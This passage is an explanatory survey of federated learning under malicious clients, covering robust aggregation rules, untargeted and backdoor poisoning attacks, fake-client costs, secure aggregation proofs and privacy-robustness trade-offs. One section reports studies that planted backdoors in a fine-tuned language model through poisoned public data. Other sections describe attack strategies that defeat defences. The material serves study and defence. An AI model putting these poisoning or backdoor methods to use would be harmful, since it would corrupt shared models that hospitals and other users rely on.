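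Without a server, the clients must also agree on when to stop training. They cannot easily tell a client that has finished from one that has crashed, because both stop sending messages. In the design by Akkinepally and colleagues, a client that hears nothing from another before a timeout marks it as crashed, and corrects this if a message arrives later. A client proposes to stop after several consecutive rounds with no detected crash and little change in the average model. It attaches this signal to its model, and every client that receives the signal passes it on. If clients crash often, the count of such rounds keeps returning to zero and training continues to its maximum number of rounds.

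Clients can also prepare for server outages. Split learning normally stops when the server does, because the server runs part of the neural network. *SuperSFL* (2026) gives each client a small classifier so that it can keep training during an outage. Accuracy on small photographs was 95.6% when the server was always available, 93.1% when it was available in half of the rounds and 86.4% when it was never available.

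In Balla and Lalis's system, one coordinator still combines the updates, but it must publish a record of each round on a ledger, where others can check and replay it. This makes it harder to leave out a client unnoticed. With 200 clients and 12 rounds, the system required 5,026 ledger transactions. If the coordinator crashes, the ledger still shows which rounds it finished, but no new model appears until someone takes over its work.

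## When participants are malicious

A hospital that records tumour volumes in the wrong unit can send the server the same update as an attacker who wants to ruin the model, and the term *Byzantine client* covers both. The term comes from a 1982 puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a server trying to detect bad updates cannot tell a deliberate one from an accidental one. But an attacker, unlike a broken memory chip, can adapt to a defence.

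### What attackers want and what they control

An *untargeted* attack makes the whole model worse. A modest loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time because the company training the model does not know how accurate it could have been. A *backdoor* changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a certain sticker (the trigger). Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changes. Researchers measure it by its *attack success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen answer.

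Attackers also differ in what they control. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes a client's records, for instance by giving them false labels, and the client's normal software computes the update. In *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the software and can send any update. Model poisoning is more powerful, but the attacker has to break into the device.

In a *Sybil* attack, one attacker poses as many clients. *Free riders* send made-up or careless updates to get the finished model or a reward without doing the work. If one of four equally large hospitals always reports a change of zero, the shared model moves only three-quarters as far in each round as it would with the other three alone.

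### Rules that resist outliers

Suppose four honest clients want to raise a weight by 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and an attacker sends 50. The average of the honest updates is 1.05, but the average of all five is 10.84. *Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that a minority of bad updates cannot distort much.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds the updates and divides by five | 10.84 |
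| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest value and averages the rest | 1.1 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Norm clipping, with a limit of 2 | Shortens longer updates to the limit, then averages | 1.24 |

In a model with millions of weights, the median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately, while Krum and norm clipping treat each update as a whole. If the server expects at most $f$ Byzantine clients among $n$, Krum gives update $g_i$ the score

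$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $g_i$, and the lowest score wins. With five clients and one attacker, each update is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The updates 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and 50 scores about 4,770. Krum's guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates instead of using only one.

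Norm clipping, which differential privacy also uses, does not exclude any client, so an attacker with enough fake clients can still change the model substantially.

These rules limit an attacker's influence without removing it. Suppose that training has nearly finished and the honest updates to a weight are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average zero. If an attacker sends 0.3, the median becomes 0.1 and the weight moves. Sending 50 would have the same effect, because the median would still be 0.1. But if the attacker pushes the same way in every round, the weight keeps moving until the honest updates have shifted far enough in the other direction to bring the median back to zero.

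### When the outlier is honest

All these rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. Suppose four honest clients send 1, 1, 1 and 9, the last because its patients are unusual, and an attacker sends 1. The honest average is 3, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give 1, ignoring the client with unusual patients. Plain averaging gives 2.6, the closest to the honest average.

The attacker here did nothing conspicuous. Zhang and colleagues describe a *mimic attack*, in which malicious clients copy one honest client's update to give it more influence. In this example, a median would have ignored the unusual hospital even without an attacker. The server also cannot determine from these five numbers alone whether the client that sent 9 is honest.

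Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules without attackers, on small photographs divided unevenly among 1,000 clients. Plain averaging, the trimmed mean and norm clipping all reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, since it bases each round on a single client's data. Dang and colleagues cite experiments with much more skewed data ($\alpha = 0.1$ in a Dirichlet partition) in which both Krum and the median had poor accuracy.

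Two remedies mix the updates before the server applies a robust rule, so that honest updates look more alike. Without mixing, if five honest clients send 1, three honest clients send 9 and an attacker sends 1, the median of all nine updates is 1, while the honest average is 4.

*Bucketing* shuffles the clients, divides them into small groups, averages the updates within each group, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. With three groups of three, a group with one 9 and two 1s averages 3.67. The median of the three group averages is 3.67 in 81 of the 84 ways to place the three 9s, and it is 1 only when all three land in the same group. However, one attacker can corrupt its whole group's average, so the median of the three groups withstands only one attacker, compared with four for the median of the nine separate updates.

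*Nearest-neighbour mixing* replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself, which here means eight of the nine. The mixture for each client that sent 1 averages six 1s and two 9s, giving 3, and the mixture for each client that sent 9 is 4. The median of the mixtures is 3. If the attacker had sent 1,000 instead, every honest client's mixture would exclude it and equal 4, the honest average.

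Neither method can preserve the influence of a very small minority. In the five-client example, mixing turns the 9 into a 3 and leaves the other four at 1, so the median is still 1. Both methods also require the server to have access to individual updates, or at least small groups of them, and mixing requires it to compare every pair of clients.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

Most research on poisoning has assumed that attackers control a large share of clients, in some cases up to 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this is unrealistic for phones, since 25% of a keyboard app's billion installations would be 250 million phones. They considered it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. An attacker would have to buy or break into the devices, avoid detection by security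 software and keep up with frequent changes to the training task. Someone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer could reach many more phones, but would probably control the server as well.

They then tested untargeted attacks at these shares in simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. The table gives the final model's accuracy with plain averaging.

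| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper calls plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, which is fair for poisoned data but too strong for poisoned updates, since one malicious client in 10,000 reduced accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Its finding on simple defences is stronger, because with rules such as norm clipping, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings even when 1% of clients were malicious. Capping the amount of data each client may contribute was also very effective against poisoned data.

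The shares are based on the assumption that every client is a real device. According to *MPAF* (2022), the conclusion does not hold for attackers who add fake clients, because adding them costs much less than breaking into phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately left this case out because they think a company whose system admits millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before it deploys federated learning.

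*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices fake clients at about a dollar each. In a federation of 3,400 genuine clients with norm clipping, adding 179 fakes (5% of the total) reduced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and adding 1,458 (30%) reduced it by 17 points. At the same price, enough fakes to make up 5% of a federation like Gboard's Japanese one, with 35.5 million eligible phones, would cost nearly $1.9 million if none were caught.

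Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) designed a stronger attack in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They found that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because they pushed more than a third of the weights in opposite directions from one round to the next. Their attack pushes in the same direction every round, but less strongly when the server seems to be filtering it out. It needs neither honest clients' data nor knowledge of the defence. They tested it with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, a tenth of whom took part in each round. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

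| Rule | Handwritten digits, no attack | Handwritten digits, attacked | Shopping records, no attack | Shopping records, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Median | 5% | 86% | 17% | 71% |
| Trimmed mean | 2% | 89% | 8% | 54% |
| Multi-Krum | 2% | 75% | 11% | 74% |
| Norm clipping | 2% | 90% | 8% | 71% |

Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time on the digits and 99% on the shopping records. On small photographs, the researchers used only 60 fake clients, 5% of the number of genuine ones, to break six of the eight defences they tested.

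*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes an attack in which each infected device works alone, using only its own data and the models that the server sends it. Earlier attacks with compromised devices needed the devices to coordinate, which makes them easier to detect. The new attack got past eight defences. It still requires malware on many phones, however. Mouri and colleagues cite earlier estimates that an attacker needs about 20% of the clients, which would be 200,000 devices in a federation of a million.

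Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-examined the realism question most directly, in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They tested six backdoor attacks with 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. Many earlier studies assumed instead that a fixed number of attackers takes part in every round. To have at least four malicious clients among the ten in 99% of rounds, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100.

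Under these conditions the backdoors became weaker and less stable. Their success depended heavily on the data, and adding malicious clients did not always help. On one set of shopping records, an attack succeeded at one particular share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which any operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles, even though the researchers had weakened the attacker. The researchers used plain averaging without any defence, which is realistic because only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed offered a robust aggregation rule.

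These results are more compatible than they look. A federation of phones that clips updates and verifies devices faces little risk from untargeted attacks, because few attackers can control a large enough share of the participants. If anyone can join with an emulated phone, attackers can reach the high shares assumed in the attack papers, and the simple rules fail. This argument does not settle the risk from backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test.

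### Ten companies and a language model

In a federation of ten organisations, one bad member is 10% of the participants, so shares such as 0.01% aren't meaningful. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered model poisoning unlikely in such federations, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. The remaining risk is that members train on bad data without knowing it.

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten honest clients fine-tune a language model with 7 billion weights using low-rank adapters. Some of the clients' training text came from public sources that an attacker had contaminated to plant a backdoor. When 10% of all the training data was contaminated and spread across the clients, the backdoor succeeded 93% to 99.5% of the time. With 2%, it still succeeded more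 than 70% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

With the proportion of poisoned data fixed at 10%, the attack's success rate rose from below 1% when one client in ten was affected to above 60% when four were. A consortium of ten is unlikely to include four attackers, but four of its members could plausibly have downloaded the same poisoned public dataset.

Zhao and colleagues' results are more favourable than their claim that existing defences are ineffective against this threat. Krum and a filter called FreqFed kept the success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. All the defences failed when most clients were affected, as robust rules inevitably do. The clients held similar mixtures of data, which helps Krum, so a federation of a law firm, a hospital and a bank might not get the same protection.

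Other studies report different attack success rates for language models. In *SafeLM* (2026), a backdoor succeeded 91% of the time with plain averaging and 23% with Krum, and a median-based filter kept the rate below 7% when 20% of clients were malicious. In *FedGraph* (2026), attack success with plain averaging rose from 38% to 75% as the attackers poisoned more of their data, but the heavier poisoning made them easier to detect. FedGraph's defence groups clients with very similar updates, because attackers with a common goal tend to send more similar updates than honest clients do.

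The danger can also depend more on which data malicious clients hold than on how many of them there are. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an image model that ten clients fine-tuned while the malicious ones put false labels on pictures of circles. When five clients were malicious, they held half of all the training data but only 21% of the circle pictures, and the attack succeeded 0.6% of the time, no better than chance errors. When three were malicious, they held 64% of the circle pictures and the attack succeeded 12.6% of the time. A hospital that holds most of a federation's cases of a rare disease could therefore corrupt what the model learns about that disease, even if it is only one of many clients.

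In ordinary fine-tuning on one pool of data, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). If that also held for federations, a large one would be no safer than a small one. But in federated averaging, a client's poisoned examples affect only its own update, which the server then averages with the other clients' updates. Zhao and colleagues found a sharp difference between one affected client and four, which suggests that this dilution helps.

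### Trusted data, reputations and verified devices

Some defences use information that the updates alone do not contain. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small, clean dataset of its own and uses its own update $g_0$ as a reference. It gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score

$$S_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. It then rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by their scores. If the server's update is (1, 0), an attacker who sends (−50, 0) gets a score of 0 and has no influence, while an honest client that sends (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8. However, an honest client whose unusual data produce (0, 2) also scores 0. The method protects a minority only if the server's dataset represents it.

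Evidence on trusted data is mixed. Mouri and colleagues found that trusted data can help against their attack, but they object that a federated learning server should not hold client data. This objection is weaker if the data are public, although public data may not resemble what people type on their phones. In tests by Xie and colleagues, FLTrust's error on handwritten digits rose from 3% to 89%.

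Reputation systems rate clients by their behaviour over many rounds. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines a client's performance, how unusual its updates are and how consistently it has behaved. The server gives suspicious clients less weight and excludes only the least trustworthy, so that an honest client with unusual data or a temporary network problem can recover. In tests with 100 clients, 5% to 30% of them malicious, *FLARE* improved robustness by up to 16% over other methods.

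Scoring participants by reputation suits hospitals, but phones take part too seldom to earn one. To link a phone's contributions, the server would also have to recognise the phone each time it returned. Attackers can behave well until the server trusts them, and then attack.

A server can also require proof that a client runs unmodified software on a genuine device. This makes fake clients expensive and rules out most model poisoning, but a phone running unmodified software will still train on false data its owner types in. Google's newer Gboard system has the same limitation, since a malicious phone cannot fabricate a model update but can still poison the data it uploads.

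The costs fall on different machines. The table assumes a 40-megabyte model and a gateway that serves 130 devices.

| Defence | Cost on the device | Cost on the server or gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | One pass over the update | A running total of 40 megabytes |
| Median or trimmed mean | None | Storing all 130 updates, or 5.2 gigabytes |
| Krum or nearest-neighbour mixing | None | The same storage, and comparing 8,385 pairs of updates |
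| Trusted data | None | Collecting suitable data and training on it every round |
| Reputation scores | None | A history for every client |
| Verified devices | Security hardware and regular checks | Checking each device's proof |

Clipping is the only robust rule in the table that adds almost no load to a small gateway. The median needs 5.2 gigabytes of memory, more than many single-board computers have. Some defences with formal guarantees train several models on different groups of clients and combine the models' predictions, so a device may have to store every model. Ten models of 40 megabytes each would take up 400 megabytes.

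Cheap sensors often can't run verified software, as they may lack security hardware and get few updates. An attacker who can reach a vibration sensor can also produce false readings without touching its software, simply by shaking the pump. The factory's engineers therefore have to screen the readings at the gateway, for example by comparing them with those from neighbouring sensors on the same machine.

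## How privacy, robustness and differing data limit one another

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1, and an attacker sent 50. With masking, the server would receive a total of 54.2 from five clients. It could calculate the average, 10.84, but could not tell that one client had sent 50. Masks cancel when the server adds the updates, but most robust rules sort or compare them. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, nobody knew in 2019 whether such rules could run efficiently under secure aggregation.

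A robust rule can also reveal more than a sum does, however well the cryptography works. A median, for example, is one client's exact value rather than a combination of all clients' values. According to *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026), someone who eavesdrops on clients computing a median unavoidably learns which client holds the median and which clients lie above or below it.

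### Proving that a hidden update is small

Norm clipping is the easiest robust rule to combine with masking, because it treats each update separately. The server needs only an assurance that every client has clipped its own. In Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues' *RoFL* (2021), each client proves this:

1. The client rounds its values to small whole numbers and sends a *commitment* to each one. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment hides the value from the server and prevents the client from changing it later.
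2. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof that every committed value lies within an agreed range.
3. To limit the length of the whole update, the client also commits to the square of each value and proves that the squares add up to less than a limit.

Limiting the length still requires the range proof, because the numbers wrap around. If they wrap to 0 at 100, the square of 10 is 0, so an attacker could submit a large value whose square is small.

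For 8,192 values, a client on a rented cloud machine took 5.5 seconds to produce a range proof of about 1 megabyte, compared with 33 kilobytes for the unprotected values. The server can save work by checking a random sample of values, which it chooses after the client has committed to all of them. If an attacker exceeds the limit in 100 of 10,000 values, a check of 500 values misses all 100 with a probability of about 0.6%. Sampling does not work for a limit on the total length, because a single oversized value can exceed it.

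Limiting the length of each client's update works well against crude attacks. In simulations with 30 clients per round, an attacker in a single round planted a backdoor in a digit classifier by multiplying its update by 30, and a length limit stopped this. An attacker present in every round kept the backdoor working more than 95% of the time until a tighter limit stopped it, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The limits did much less against backdoors on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. Few honest clients hold such examples, so their updates do little to remove the backdoor.

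When a check fails in RoFL, the server abandons the round, so a malicious client can waste every round it joins. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) presents a protocol that removes only the offending client. Each client encrypts its update with its own short key, and a committee helps the server recover the sum of the keys, much as in Willow. This takes three exchanges of messages, while ACORN-robust, the closest earlier protocol, takes 9 to 13 for 500 to 2,000 clients. If 1% of clients miss each deadline, about 3% drop out over three exchanges and more than 10% over eleven, which is too many for a protocol designed to survive 10% dropouts.

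The proofs still require a lot of computation and communication. For about 16,000 values, a client needs about 15 seconds on one core of an Apple M4 processor and sends 660 kilobytes, ten times the size of the unprotected values. Ma and colleagues designed the protocol for small models and guarantee privacy only against an honest-but-curious server. Designers of some earlier protocols claimed that these could withstand a malicious server, but according to Ma and colleagues, nobody has proved this for the versions that also check clients' inputs.

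Newer, shorter proofs reduce only part of the traffic. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of values, but the client still sends one commitment per weight.

### Small groups, several servers and protected hardware

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) based *FedGT* on an idea from medical testing, where a laboratory can mix several people's blood samples and test the mixtures. They divided 15 clients into eight overlapping groups of four and ran secure aggregation in each group. The server tested every group's sum on 100 labelled examples and used the pattern of failed tests to work out which clients were probably malicious. If a client belongs to two groups and only those two fail, that client is the likely malicious one. One testing round was enough and took about twice the traffic of ordinary secure aggregation.

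Overlapping groups can weaken privacy, because the server could subtract one group's sum from another's, as it can with sums from different rounds. Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore chose groups for which no combination of sums isolates fewer than four clients. This gives the same privacy as secure aggregation over four clients, which is far weaker than secure aggregation over all 15. The method can also raise false alarms and exclude honest clients from training. A hospital with unusual patients is at particular risk, because its group may do badly on the server's examples.

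Robust rules can also run on encrypted updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) did this for Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust with two or more servers, and accuracy on small photographs fell only slightly when 40% of the clients were malicious. This can take a great deal of computation, though. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* cites an encrypted trimmed mean that took over two minutes for nine clients and 713,000 weights, 110 times as long as an encrypted sum. Using only a sample of the clients cut this to 39 seconds.

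Using several servers also creates a trade-off between dependability and privacy. *Prio* (2017), a system for private statistics, keeps data private as long as one server is honest, but gives correct results only if all servers are honest. If five servers must still produce a result when one is faulty, the other four must be able to finish without it. Four colluding servers could then also read the data, so privacy holds against at most three colluding servers instead of four.

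Inside a trusted execution environment, the server's program can read individual updates while the operator cannot, so the server can apply any robust rule. Computing a median is resource-intensive there too, because 6,500 updates of 20 megabytes take up 130 gigabytes of protected memory or require repeated passes over encrypted storage. Guarding against a dishonest operator who restarts the machine adds overhead. In the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier, a group of protected servers took about twice as long as a single one. Clients must also trust the hardware, despite the physical attacks described earlier.

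### Attackers can hide in the noise

Differential privacy conflicts with robust aggregation rules even when the server can read every update. If honest clients with updates near 1 add noise with a standard deviation of 5, an attacker who sends an update of 8 no longer stands out.

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) measured the effect on a task with one rare class. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the rare cases and raises few false alarms. Without attackers or noise, plain averaging scored 0.722.

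| Under attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Robust rule | 0.393 | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean helped in both cases, but noise removed most of its benefit. Its advantage over plain averaging with noise shrank further when $\varepsilon$ fell below about 10, because the trimmed mean depends on the order of the values and noise changes that order.

A better algorithm could do only so much about this. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the error of any private and robust method is at least

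$$\frac{d}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{n\,(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n} .$$

- The error is the amount by which the finished model's loss, averaged over the honest clients, exceeds the lowest possible value.
- $n$ is the number of clients, and up to $f$ of them are malicious.
- $m$ is the number of records per client, and $d$ the number of weights in the model.
- $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget for one record, which the guarantee protects from the server and from all other clients.
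- $G^2$ limits how much the honest clients differ. It is the largest allowed average of the squared distance between a client's gradient and the honest clients' mean gradient.

The *privacy term*, $d/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$, applies even without attackers. One record can shift a client's average by about $1/m$, so the noise that hides it needs a standard deviation of about $1/(\varepsilon m)$ in each weight. Averaging over $n$ clients divides the variance by $n$, and summing over all weights multiplies it by $d$. To show that no method can do better, Allouah and colleagues suppose that all $n$ clients hold the same dataset. The algorithm queries that dataset $n$ times, which weakens the privacy guarantee to roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Substituting this value into a known lower bound on the error for a single dataset gives the privacy term.

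The *attack term*, $fG^2/n$, applies even without privacy. Suppose that 90 of 100 clients report 0, the other ten report 3.2, and up to ten clients are malicious. If the ten reporting 3.2 are malicious, the honest average is 0. If they are honest and ten of the others are malicious, the honest average is 0.36. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its best estimate is the midpoint, 0.18, which is off by 0.18 either way. The squared error is about 0.03, while the formula, with $G^2 = 1$, gives 0.1 before constant factors.

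The *joint term*, $f/(n(\varepsilon m)^2)$, has the same form, with the variance of the noise in place of $G^2$. Noise makes honest clients look different from one another, and attackers can exploit this just as they exploit real differences. In the proof, $f$ clients have records that are all −1, $n-f-1$ clients have records that are all +1, and one client's data lies between these extremes. The server does not know which clients are malicious, so its answer must be accurate for every possible set of honest clients. A method with a small overall error must therefore estimate the one client's average with an error at most about $n/f$ times as large. Under differential privacy, the error for a single client cannot be below about $1/(\varepsilon m)^2$, and dividing this by $n/f$ gives the joint term.

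The table shows the terms, again without constant factors, for 100 clients, $\varepsilon = 0.005$, $G^2 = 1$ and a small model with 1,000 weights.

| | Privacy term | Joint term | Attack term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attackers, 1,000 records per client | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 10 attackers, 10,000 records per client | 0.004 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| 20 attackers, 10,000 records per client | 0.004 | 0.00008 | 0.2 |

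Ten times more data per client cuts the privacy and joint terms a hundredfold but leaves the attack term unchanged. A federation can reduce the attack term only by admitting fewer attackers or by making its clients' data more alike, for instance by having them agree on how to outline tumours.

The joint term is $f/d$ times the privacy term. For a model with millions of weights and ten attackers, it is negligible, but only if the server uses the best possible aggregation rule. For the median, the guarantee of Allouah and colleagues has an extra factor of $d$ in the joint term, which makes it $f$ times the privacy term, or ten times with ten attackers.

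### What happens without each assumption

The proof requires a very small $\varepsilon$. With 100 clients and 1,000 records each, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0067, which is far stricter than the values used in any deployed system. Allouah and colleagues note that an older proof technique removes this condition but gives a slightly weaker bound. Attackers must also be a minority, because no method can guarantee a useful result when half or more of the clients are malicious.

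The conflict between local privacy and robustness also depends on the assumption that malicious clients can send anything. Allouah and colleagues cite a 2022 result that the conflict disappears if attackers can falsify only their data, before their software adds the noise. This is another reason to use verified devices.

How much privacy and robustness limit each other depends most on whether clients can trust the server. If they can't, each client adds noise to its update before sending it, so the server has to compare noisy updates. A trusted server can compare clean updates and add noise to the result. In that case, privacy and robustness help each other, according to studies that Allouah and colleagues cite. Robustness limits how far any one client can shift the result, so little noise is needed to hide that client. In turn, privacy makes the result depend little on any one client, so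 a few attackers can't easily distort it.

These studies typically assume that honest clients have similar data, and differing data can reverse the effect. If 501 clients send +1 and 500 send −1, the median is +1, but it becomes −1 if one of the 501 switches. The noise must hide a jump of 2, whereas a plain average would move by about 0.002.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, worked out the cost for a trusted server, clients with differing data, and privacy for each client's whole dataset. For problems with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, the smallest achievable error is about

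$$\left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2}{\varepsilon^2 n^2} \;+\; \frac{f}{n}\,G^2 ,$$

again without constant and logarithmic factors. Attackers now increase the cost of privacy by a factor of at most 1.5, since $f$ is less than half of $n$. The number of records per client has disappeared, because in the worst case all of a client's records are copies of one another and extra records add nothing. $G^2$ now appears in both terms. The more clients differ, the more noise it takes to hide one of them and the more room attackers have.

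Xiang and colleagues also designed an algorithm that reaches this limit. The server replaces each client's message with a mixture of the previous noisy result and the client's new message, then takes a trimmed mean and adds noise. If the new message makes up a tenth of the mixture, the differences between clients shrink to a tenth of their size, and so does the noise needed to hide any one client. The useful signal in each round shrinks too, but it builds up over many rounds. Without the mixing, the upper bound on the error from the noise keeps growing indefinitely as training continues.

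The experiments used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, and only two classes of image per client. By the paper's formula, a trimmed mean in this setting needs about 2.2 times the noise of a plain average, but it was consistently the most accurate rule once noise was added. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update may lie from a reference point, also gave useful models, but the median did not. Without attackers, plain averaging with the same privacy remained more accurate.

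CAFCOR, a 2025 method, needs no trusted server because clients add noise that partly cancels out across clients. With ten attackers among 100 clients and a large model, the proven upper bound on its error from privacy is about 11 times what it would be without attackers, compared with 1.1 times for the method of Xiang and colleagues. Actual errors may differ from these bounds, but CAFCOR was also less accurate in the experiments.

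### What the protections cost, and whom they exclude

The rule that reaches the lower bound with a curious server is too slow for real federations because it examines every possible set of honest clients. With 100 clients and ten attackers, there are about 17 trillion such sets. The original experiments used seven clients and a model of 69 weights. A 2025 successor avoids this search, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of weights. In practice, federations must use faster rules, such as the trimmed mean, which lose more accuracy to noise.

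Training also puts extra load on phones and sensors. The table estimates this load for one round of training a keyboard model with five million weights, or 20 megabytes. The estimates are scaled up from timings reported for the 2017 masking protocol and by Ma and colleagues. The proof figures are therefore rough, and they are based on a laptop processor, so a phone would be slower.

| Protection | Computing time on one core | Data the client sends |
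|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | One pass over the update | 20 megabytes |
| Masking with 1,000 clients | About 85 seconds | Less than twice as much |
| Proof that a hidden update is within bounds | About 75 minutes | About 160 megabytes |
| Uploading encrypted data to protected hardware | Only the encryption | The training data, which may be smaller than the update |

A phone that trains only while idle and charging would often have to stop before it finished a 75-minute proof. Requiring proofs could therefore exclude owners of old phones and people who charge only briefly, causing participation bias if their data differ from everyone else's. Dang and colleagues likewise say that sensors' computing power, memory and batteries determine which sensors take part and how heavily each defence burdens them.

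Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan argue that no system can fully achieve privacy, robustness and efficiency under worst-case assumptions, and that designers should openly choose which one to relax. They describe hospital federations as private and efficient but vulnerable to poisoning, and cite an experiment in which poisoned contributions from 10% of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance. They think vehicles that must exchange updates in under 100 milliseconds have to give up some privacy instead.

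They also say that Google's keyboard does not address robustness, citing an attack in which two malicious phones planted a backdoor that worked 94% of the time. This overstates the problem. According to Lycklama and colleagues, early attacks of this kind depended on inflated updates, which the clipping needed for differential privacy already limits. The same clipping can therefore serve both privacy and robustness, although backdoors on rare inputs remain possible.

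Clipping also affects unusual clients most. In the earlier example, four honest clients sent 1, 1, 1 and 9, an attacker sent 1, and the honest average was 3. Clipping every update to 2 gives an average of 1.2, which is closer to the median of 1 than to the honest average. If the client that sent 9 also has an old computer and misses the deadline for its proof, its update is left out and the average is exactly 1.

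Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan propose that developers publish the privacy budget, the share of attackers a system withstands, traffic per client and loss of accuracy side by side. In this example, those figures would not show which client the protections had left out, so developers would also have to publish accuracy for each client or group of clients.
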